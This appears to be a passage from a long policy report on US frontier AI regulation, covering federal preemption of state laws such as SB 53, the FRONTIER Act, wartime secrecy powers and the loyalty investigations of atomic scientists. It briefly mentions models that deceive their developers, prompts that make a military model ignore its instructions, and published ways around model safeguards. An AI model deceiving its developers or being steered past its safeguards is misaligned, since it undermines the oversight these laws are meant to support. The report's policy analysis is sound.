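When Congress has written no preemption clause, judges usually assume that it did not mean to displace state health and safety laws. State laws that touch foreign affairs get less protection. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court considered an Oregon law that let foreigners inherit property only if their government met certain conditions, such as letting them keep it. Oregon's judges had used the law to criticize communist governments. The Justice Department told the Court that the law did not unduly interfere with American diplomacy, but the justices struck it down because Oregon had intruded on foreign affairs, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The Supreme Court has not struck down a state law on this ground alone since then, though the federal appeals court covering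 California did in 2012.

In later cases, the justices relied on actions the federal government had taken. Massachusetts made it harder for companies that did business with Burma to win state contracts. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma and let the president adjust them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the justices unanimously held that the Massachusetts law undermined the president's flexibility.

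*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the closest case to AI safety law, because it concerned a California law that required private companies to disclose information. Insurers doing business in the state had to disclose details of policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim on them. President Clinton had signed agreements with Germany, Austria and France to settle such claims through voluntary funds. The Court struck down California's law 5 to 4 for interfering with this approach, although the agreements did not mention preemption.

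A wartime president could try to copy this. He could, for example, sign an agreement with Japan and Taiwan to share frontier models and keep the models' abilities secret, then argue that SB 53's public reports interfere with the agreement. California would reply that it has a stronger interest in protecting its residents from catastrophe than it had in old European insurance policies, and that SB 53 already lets developers redact documents for national security. The president would struggle to get more than a few of the law's duties struck down on this basis.

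The Supreme Court has also limited what a president can do alone. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling and reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the authorities had not informed of their right to consular help. Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the justices sided with Texas and described *Garamendi* as part of a narrow line of cases about settling claims with foreign countries.

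Congress has much more power. After the Second World War it kept federal rent controls in many cities, although states normally regulate rents. A Cleveland landlord argued that the war power had ended when President Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities in December 1946. In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), the Supreme Court disagreed, because the war had caused the housing shortage and the shortage continued. Justice William O. Douglas warned that Congress could not use the war power to address every lasting effect of a war, since it would then take over the powers of the states. Congress could override SB 53 at any time under its power to regulate interstate commerce, so the case is more relevant to how long a wartime override could last.

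### Attempts to override state AI laws since 2025

The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 was the broadest attempt to override state AI laws. The Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes its defeat to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. That autumn, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill (Kleinman, *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*). This also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

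On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, under which the Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws also risked losing some federal broadband money. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that the administration was relying on presidential powers and lawsuits, whereas Congress had written the national rules for airlines and air pollution. Creating the task force therefore changed no company's duties. State laws stay in force until a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains.

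Trump's order singled out only one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. In the Justice Department's announcement (2026), one official said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security", but the department's constitutional claim did not depend on security.

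On 27 April a magistrate judge blocked enforcement of the Colorado law. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) reports that the judge did not rule on the law's merits because xAI and the state attorney general had jointly asked for the pause. The legislature then passed a narrower replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

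Squire Patton Boggs attributes the rewriting partly to pressure from the Trump administration. But Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and legislators had already tried to amend it in 2025, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. The episode is a limited guide to what could happen to SB 53, which has no discrimination rules that an equal protection suit could challenge. Still, it suggests that a state with doubts about its own law may back down before any court rules.

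The White House made its main national security argument for overriding state AI laws in a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". According to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026), states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

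The White House's reasoning would also justify overriding many state laws that nobody has proposed to remove. Shipyards and explosives plants matter to national security too, yet Congress lets about twenty states enforce their own workplace safety rules at private companies, including defense contractors. A stronger argument would identify a duty in state law that harms security and explain how. By asking Congress to act, the White House also tacitly conceded that an executive order could not override state AI laws.

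The FTC tried a different theory, voting 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The Supreme Court's 2009 ruling in *Wyeth v. Levine* helps EPIC, because the justices gave no weight to a drug regulator's assertion that its labeling rules displaced state law. The FTC's theory would also be hard to apply to SB 53, since publishing a safety plan doesn't obviously conflict with any federal consumer protection rule.

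### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill in the House, would put federal safety duties in place of the state laws it displaced. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

- All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
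- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish and follow a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a licensed outside body to assess their risks continuously.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the assessors. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development or use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Developers could challenge an order in court.

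Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through these emergency orders. That rule might have prevented some improvised restrictions. On 12 June 2026, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. A wartime president could still try to avoid the bill's limits by citing another reason, such as espionage.

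Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the bill's effect on the states between June and July. In November Trahan proposed narrowing it further, but Obernolte has not yet agreed. Their first draft, released on 4 June as part of the Great American AI Act, would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed passing it unchanged. He expected courts to judge state laws by their practical effect, as they had in the pork case, and therefore to strike down SB 53 along with some child-safety rules and a Texas law on AI-generated sexual images of children.

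| Version | State rules it would displace | Effect on a stricter state audit law |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, June 2026 | Rules specifically regulating how developers build AI models, for three years | Displaced |
| Bill, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Displaced |
| Outline, November 2026 | Rules less protective than the federal ones | Survives |

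Trahan's office said the clause in the July bill was aimed at existing statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" might seem to spare them. Under the November outline, which uses "floor preemption", those laws would survive wherever they were stricter than federal law. The outline leaves open how to judge which law is stricter. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, for example, is stricter than California's, but New York requires no independent audit. A court might compare the state and federal laws duty by duty or as a whole, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide.

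### The position after the midterms

After Democrats take over Congress in January, they will still need some Republican votes and Trump's signature to pass an AI law. Trump wants a lighter national standard than they do, so neither side can easily impose its preferred form of preemption. In the spring, Sacks said that Congress could pass an AI law within months. But at a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and EPIC's director all doubted that it would pass a comprehensive one within a year (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

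According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act had only been referred to committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. At the end of November, Trahan had still not released the full text of her revision. If the House and Senate don't pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

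The elections may also lead more states to pass AI safety laws or defend them in court. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio, Lau and colleagues report. Such laws have some Republican support too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, plans to bring Utah's frontier AI bill back in the coming session.

### The wartime case for one national rule

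A war would strengthen the case for a single federal rule. Only the federal government conducts wars and negotiates with allies, so if a frontier model became a weapon, a state would seem to have no more right to set conditions on it than on a torpedo. Developers might also have to report incidents to several state offices that could not protect military secrets. A governor who opposed the war could use a safety law to obstruct it.

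Bullock's version of the argument doesn't depend on favoring speed. He argues that if AI becomes dangerous enough to need serious regulation, only the federal government will have the expertise, money and constitutional authority to provide it, and it cannot build that capacity in a few days or months. He thinks Illinois will struggle to make its audits meaningful, because its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules and the companies pay their own auditors. Without a federal statute, he expects national security agencies to handle each danger as it comes, using powers Congress designed for other purposes.

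This is a good argument for a federal law, but a much weaker one for removing state laws before a federal law is working. The FRONTIER Act would give its rule-writers 180 days to set minimum standards, and the first useful audits would come later. If a blockade began before then and the state laws had already lapsed, developers might have no binding safety duties in the blockade's first months.

A presidential order would not solve the problem of conflicting rules either, because it would not repeal state law. A state attorney general could still sue a developer that relied on the order. Even Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors lighter AI rules, said that the authority to preempt state law ultimately lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

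State safety duties also seem unlikely to slow defense work much. SB 53 already gives way to federal contracts that conflict with it, and Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three state laws as substantially identical. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses, but the heaviest duties in these laws apply to a few of the richest AI companies. If Illinois's 72-hour deadline or another duty interfered with military work during a war, Congress could suspend that duty for military work and leave the rest of the law in force.

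The final reply is that federal oversight of civilian AI could weaken during a blockade, because federal testers would probably concentrate on military needs and the administration might let the voluntary accord lapse. A state that still received incident reports about civilian models might learn that a chatbot was helping people make a toxin. But it would have little ability to investigate a classified project, so keeping state laws would preserve only part of the oversight that AI needs.

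### What a war would change

A war would probably first change the votes in Congress. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 is a poor guide, because it concerned a long, broad moratorium in peacetime. A wartime president could ask for less, such as a suspension of state reporting duties for models in military use. If all 44 Republicans in the new Senate agreed, a bill would need 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes. That seems possible for a narrow exemption after an attack on American forces, but unlikely for a general ban on state AI laws, which Republican critics such as Fiefia would also oppose.

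The easiest way to override state AI laws would be through a defense bill. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, and few members want to vote against one, least of all in wartime. Party leaders and committee chairs settle much of the final text in private negotiations, so a short preemption clause could appear shortly before the vote without a hearing. A member who objected would have to vote against the whole bill, including military pay. Defense bills already attract AI measures. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip sales to China to the year-end defense bill for 2027.

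House Republican leaders failed to preempt state AI laws through a defense bill in 2025, and Democrats will lead the negotiations from January. Preemption would then need the consent of Democratic chairs, some of whom might agree to it in exchange for federal duties like those in the FRONTIER Act. A defense bill could therefore also become the first federal frontier AI safety law, probably with a broad exemption for military models.

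A war would change Congress more than it would change how judges read statutes. In 1943, during the Second World War, the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum milk price against a dairy that supplied an Army camp, because Congress had not clearly displaced the state's rule. Judges today would probably defer to the president's account of a military danger but still ask what Congress had authorized. Deference would matter most in the first weeks, when a judge had to decide whether to block a state law temporarily. If the judge blocked it, a developer could go months without reporting while the case continued, even if the state eventually won.

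A wartime override might also last much longer than the fighting. After *Woods*, a court would be unlikely to end it just because of a ceasefire, especially if chips were still scarce. A clause tied to a declared national emergency could last longer still. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it forty-five years later. State officials would therefore have good reason to ask for a fixed expiry date.

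## Secrecy and public knowledge of frontier AI

The state AI laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely heavily on publication, and both let developers redact passages to protect national security. If the government classified much of the developers' work during a war, the laws would stay in force, but the public would learn little from what developers published.

### What the public learns now

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. Companies began doing this voluntarily, but a system card now also counts as the public report that SB 53 requires with each new or substantially modified model. Under the law's text in AGORA, every frontier developer must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include their risk summaries and say how far outside evaluators took part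 in the assessments. Several system cards exceed a hundred pages, so much of their content goes beyond what the law requires, and a company could leave it out next time.

The safety plans that large developers publish must explain, among other topics, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects model weights and manages the risks of models it uses only in-house.

California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, so the public sees only anonymized totals. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce these in a yearly report, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later, according to the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Neither state's report may include anything that would compromise national security.

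Many incidents fall outside this system. SB 53 covers a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer in ways that make such harm more likely. The Hugging Face break-in did not kill anyone, so it may not have qualified. The public knows about it because the companies disclosed it. Random Lengths News reports that Newsom's experts want the state to expand incident reporting.

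No state yet requires an outside evaluation. California's new laws on auditors let developers decide whether to have one, although Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. An order Newsom signed in September also raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside the companies.

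| Source of information | What the public sees | Law or goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| System card | A summary of uses, risks and test results, and often much more | Law for the summary, goodwill for the rest |
| Safety plan | The plan, with any redactions | Law, for large developers |
| Incident report to the state | Yearly anonymized totals | Law |
| Company's own account of an incident | Whatever the company chooses | Goodwill |
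| Quarterly summary of risks from in-house models | Nothing, because it goes to the state in confidence | Law |
| Outside evaluation | Whatever the company chooses; in Illinois, redacted audits from 2028 | Goodwill until 2028 |

These rules were meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that legislators who act early may entrench bad policy, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had called "trust but verify". AEI usually favors light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency.

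Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply with the law, so it has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. These would be scarce for classified work, because an employee who described it to a reporter would risk prison.

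### What the laws let developers withhold

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with any federal or state law. No official has to approve the redactions. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years but has no duty to send it to anyone. The redaction clause in New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the act's original version would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see the unredacted plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that laws in other countries also often let developers publish their safety plans in redacted form.

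The words "any federal law" matter most in a war. If a federal agency lawfully classified information about a model's hacking abilities, the developer could immediately delete it from the system card, without a court ruling that federal law preempted SB 53.

A developer could also avoid writing a system card. The duty applies when a company makes a model available to a third party, but not if the third party mainly wants to evaluate it. A model that the NSA only tested would need no public report, and neither would one that the developer used only in-house. During a chip shortage, companies might well reserve their most capable models for themselves and the government, and the public would then know less about those models than about weaker ones.

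Incident reports could also go to the federal government instead of the states. California may let developers satisfy its reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require them to send the state anything. New York offers the same option but requires a copy of every report. The difference is a matter of paperwork in peacetime, but in a war New York's copy might be the only one outside the federal government.

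### Secrecy powers that a war could extend

An order that President Barack Obama signed in 2009 lets the government classify information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls. The order doesn't normally cover a company's own research, but a contract can change that. If the Navy paid a developer to adapt a model to search Chinese networks for flaws, the Navy could classify the adapted model, its test results and details of any accident during the work. The order forbids officials to classify something merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but officials are usually the ones who judge whether they have done so. Classification would probably spread fastest in a war, because the government would need only more contracts, not a new law.

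The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can bind people who have no contract with the government. The Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defense agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Anyone who willfully disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. The Patent Office's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes separate orders for export-controlled data and classified data, and a general order for everything else.

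A secrecy order normally lasts a year, and the agency can renew it. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, an order in force during a war continues without yearly renewal until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a declared national emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency that Truman proclaimed during the Korean War kept its legal effect until 1978.

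At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020, and the Navy and Air Force issued most of them. None of the new orders applied to private inventors whose work the government had no stake in, though 25 had the year before. The Federation has also noted that the government does not publish its criteria, so outsiders cannot judge whether the orders are necessary. The history of these orders partly fits the ratchet effect. The Patent Office lifted 6,575 wartime orders after 1945, according to *Invention Secrecy Act*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, but nearly 2,400 orders were in force again by 1951.

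The Act would do little to hide frontier AI, because it applies only to people who seek patents, and developers protect their model weights and training methods as trade secrets instead.

The Atomic Energy Act goes much further by treating information about the design of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from library books. AI developers already have to take account of this, because an employee who published a model's workable bomb design in a system card could break the law. No equivalent rule covers a model's ability to design a virus or attack a power grid. Congress could write one during a war, and it would be the most drastic option, since it could silence university researchers and journalists who had never signed a contract or seen a secret document.

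Export controls restrict the transfer of technical information to foreigners, including those inside the United States. They generally exempt published information, so they mostly affect what people share privately. President Biden's Commerce Department extended them to the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Even without the rule, the department issued an export control order against a single model, Fable 5, in June 2026. In a war, such an order could keep foreign researchers from examining a model for safety problems.

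### Physicists, a magazine and government websites

Scientists have sometimes kept research secret without a law requiring it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible and asked colleagues to withhold their findings. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published evidence that a chain reaction could work. In 1940, with Europe at war, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organized a committee, and American journals sent it their papers on fission. Authors agreed to delay publication, and some papers on plutonium did not appear until 1946.

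The halt in publishing fission research may have hindered Germany's nuclear work. Enrico Fermi, at Szilard's urging, withheld measurements showing that very pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce, although historians disagree about how much this slowed them. But the halt also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American and British papers on fission had stopped, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

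AI developers have already stopped publishing much of what a similar halt would cover. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. A wartime halt would therefore have more effect on research into how models fail. It would also be harder to arrange than in 1940, because developers compete for customers and a few publish their models' weights.

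In 1979 the government sued to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from interviews, factory tours and published material, but the government argued that the article contained Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren blocked it in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while a delay would do the magazine much less harm. He ruled this way partly because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed such injunctions. Congress had passed no comparable law covering the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court let newspapers print in 1971.

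Researchers then found that the government had mistakenly left a report with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* published the article in November, and no higher court decided whether the Restricted Data rules violate the First Amendment.

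The US government has no statute like the Atomic Energy Act that it could use to stop a researcher from publishing a way around a model's safeguards. It would have to convince a judge that publication would cause grave and immediate harm, which it failed to do in the Pentagon Papers case. A judge might still grant a short delay in the first week of a blockade. The *Progressive* case suggests that the delay would work only if nobody else had found the same method.

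After September 11, officials mostly removed information the government itself had published. In October 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its whole website offline and later restored it in stages. The Environmental Protection Agency removed data on the accident risks of chemical plants, and the government asked libraries to destroy a disc about water supplies. Attorney General Ashcroft also told agencies that the Justice Department would defend them if they had a sound legal basis for refusing requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

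Congress went further in the 2002 Homeland Security Act. If a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, nobody can obtain it through a freedom-of-information request, and agencies cannot use it directly in a civil suit against the company. An official who leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. Supporters argued companies would otherwise keep quiet about their weaknesses, while critics feared companies would use the law to hide hazards from people living nearby.

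Many of the removals seem to have protected little. In 2004 researchers at the RAND Corporation examined 629 federal sources of geographic data and judged that about 6 percent might help an attacker. No more than 1 percent were both useful to an attacker and unavailable elsewhere. The 2002 exemption remains law. In a war, an AI developer could therefore send the department a report about a flaw in a model that runs power stations, and keep the report from the public for as long as it wished.

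### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Secrecy is most useful when an enemy lacks the information, could use it and would struggle to work it out alone. Model weights meet all these conditions, and so might a list of prompts that made a military model ignore its instructions. But none of the three state laws requires a company to publish either. A safety plan is much less useful to an enemy, because it mostly explains who in the company checks for danger and what would make them delay a release.

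Test results are harder to classify sensibly. If a system card revealed that a new model could break into port software, Chinese spies would know which company to target, but American ports would know to fix their software. Security researchers often handle similar problems by warning the software's owner privately and publishing once the flaw is fixed. A wartime rule could similarly delay the release of a sensitive result for, say, ninety days instead of hiding it indefinitely.

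Delay would also limit the damage to lawmaking. Newsom's experts wrote their proposals after dozens of incidents became public. If agencies had classified those incidents, legislators would have heard about them only from officials, who might be using the same models and be reluctant to restrict them. Even before any war, the public cannot see the cyber test that the June executive order created. Diana Kelley of the security company Noma said in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) that without disclosure duties and real consequences, a voluntary review "could look reassuring without materially reducing risk".

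Officials can also use secrecy to hide negligence. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while carrying secret electronic equipment. Widows of three civilians on board sued, but the Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal. The report, declassified decades later, described poor maintenance and said almost nothing about the secret equipment. Relatives of people killed by a military AI model could face the same refusal.

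### Oversight that works in secret

Evaluators with security clearances are the most direct substitute for public scrutiny. JASON, a group of scientists who mostly work at universities, has advised the government on classified matters since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed whether the plutonium cores of American warheads were wearing out and found that most types would last more than 100 years. The finding weakened the case for a new factory to make replacements, and the government published a summary. A similar group could test military AI models and publish its main conclusions. But JASON works only for agencies that hire it. The Pentagon ended its contract in 2019, although another agency kept the group going.

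AI evaluators would also need access to the models. Collin Hogue-Spears, a manager at a software security company, told SecureWorld that existing laws give the government "no obvious basis" for making developers submit models. The Defense Production Act lets officials demand information, but that probably doesn't include the model itself.

Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, already have access to secret programs. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had misused letters that let it demand records without a judge's approval, and that it had understated their number to Congress. The FBI then tightened its procedures. The NSA's inspector general wrote a detailed history of the agency's warrantless surveillance in 2009, but the public read it only after Snowden leaked a draft four years later. Inspectors general also risk dismissal,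 and Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was Congress's strongest overseer of secret programs. Many of the bomb's scientists had campaigned for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the committee and required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Its nine members from each house became unusually expert, and it could write legislation itself. Its public hearings on radioactive fallout in the late 1950s gave critics of nuclear testing information that they could not have collected alone.

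The committee was less useful as a restraint. Its chairman in 1949, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and later members promoted nuclear power so strongly that critics doubted they would enforce safety. Other members of Congress had trouble challenging a committee that knew secrets they did not. Congress abolished it in 1977, after moving nuclear safety regulation to a separate agency.

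Congress may soon consider a similar committee for AI. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, and that Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee. But some incoming chairs are lobbying against a House committee to protect their own authority, and on 1 December Van Hollen lost his bid to lead the Senate Democrats. If a Taiwan war began without such a committee, most oversight of classified AI would fall to the armed services and intelligence committees, where safety would compete with the needs of the war.

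State governments would see even less. The Department of Homeland Security already gives some state officials security clearances so that it can share warnings about terrorism, and Congress could extend this to the offices that receive AI incident reports. States could also act alone by requiring developers to file every unredacted safety plan under seal, as New York's original bill would have allowed, except for text that federal law forbids them to share. They could also require each company to publish the number of passages it had removed on national security grounds. The Patent Office's yearly count of secrecy orders doesn't reveal any inventions, but it showed outsiders that the number of new orders nearly tripled in 2024.

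## Charges of disloyalty: atomic scientists and AI safety advocates

Some of the physicists who had secretly built the atomic bomb began campaigning publicly as soon as the Second World War ended. Within a year they had helped to pass a major law, and over the next decade several of them lost clearances, passports or jobs. Their history is the best available test of the premise that critics of a strategic technology suffer for their criticism. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the federal government controlled nearly everything nuclear physicists needed for their work, whereas most AI safety advocates work for private organizations.

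### The campaign for civilian control

In June 1945, seven scientists on the Manhattan Project in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department a secret report. They argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior physicists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July, Leo Szilard collected 70 signatures for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. Truman did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima, and in August the army refused to let Szilard publish it.

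The scientists had more success once they could speak openly. The War Department backed a bill that would have put atomic energy under military control, with strict secrecy rules. Scientists from the project's laboratories formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and went to Washington to lobby against the bill. Szilard and another physicist, Edward Condon, led the case for civilian control. Condon helped draft the alternative, which Senator Brien McMahon sponsored. It put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. But the scientists lost much of the argument about secrecy, because the same law created the category of Restricted Data.

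*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One pair of researchers describes 1944 to 1951 as a rare opening, when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive or extreme. The boldest of these, to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, failed as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. The opening came from the shock of the bomb, at the end of a war the United States had won. A Taiwan war would give AI safety advocates a similar opening only if AI played a conspicuous part in it, and perhaps only after the fighting had stopped.

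### The attack on Edward Condon

The House Committee on Un-American Activities hunted for communists in American life. In June 1946, before the atomic energy law had passed, it began investigating the politics of scientists at Oak Ridge, one of the Manhattan Project's laboratories. J. Parnell Thomas, a Republican member who opposed civilian control of atomic energy, wrote in a magazine that scientists had a weakness for signing petitions and joining groups that were often communist fronts. He became the committee's chairman after Republicans won the House that November (Wang 2001, *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*).

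In March 1947 Truman set up a loyalty program that required federal employees to obtain loyalty clearance or lose their jobs. Scientists on secret projects also needed a security clearance. Investigators looked into opinions as well as conduct. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in his diary that they recorded support for collective bargaining or the international control of atomic energy as "derogatory information".

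Condon by then directed the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. On 1 March 1948 Thomas's committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It did not accuse him of any illegal act. Its evidence was mainly that he knew foreigners and left-wingers and belonged to a society that exchanged published research with Soviet scientists. The committee also quoted an FBI letter about his contact with a man whom a confessed spy had accused of espionage, but left out the next sentence, in which the FBI said it had no evidence that the contact was related to spying.

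About 150 scientists, nine of them Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in Condon's honor, and the main scientific societies defended him. The Commerce Department and the AEC both cleared him, and in September 1948 Truman appeared on stage with him and denounced smears against scientists. Thomas later went to prison for payroll fraud.

A congressman revived the charges in April 1951, when Condon was also facing a second loyalty review, and Condon left that summer for a well-paid job in industry. In 1954 the Navy cleared him for a secret project, then revoked the clearance after a newspaper reported it. Vice President Richard Nixon, then campaigning, took credit for the revocation. New York University offered Condon a post but withdrew the offer amid rumors that it would lose federal money. By his own count, four boards had cleared him by the time he stopped seeking clearance. Wang notes that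 he was never out of work for long. But the repeated investigations had worn him down, and a friend thought he was never as cheerful again.

### Oppenheimer and Pauling

In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the AEC's scientific advisers considered whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and all eight members present advised against doing so. Six thought the United States should never build such a weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the decision to depend on whether the Soviet Union promised to renounce it too. Truman ordered the work to continue on 31 January 1950. Two days later the British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos. He was one of several real spies, and their exposure made it easier to believe charges against innocent scientists.

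In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him 24 charges. All but one concerned his communist friends and relatives and his false statements to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. After a closed hearing the following spring, a three-man board judged him loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. The AEC also voted against restoring it, 4 to 1, on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract ended.

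The evidence that the government punished Oppenheimer for his advice is mixed. He had admitted lying to security officers, and the AEC majority said it relied on his character and associations. But officials had known most of this for years and had kept clearing him. His views on the hydrogen bomb had made him powerful enemies, including Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman. The FBI also listened to his conversations with his lawyers. In December 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death in 1967, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules.

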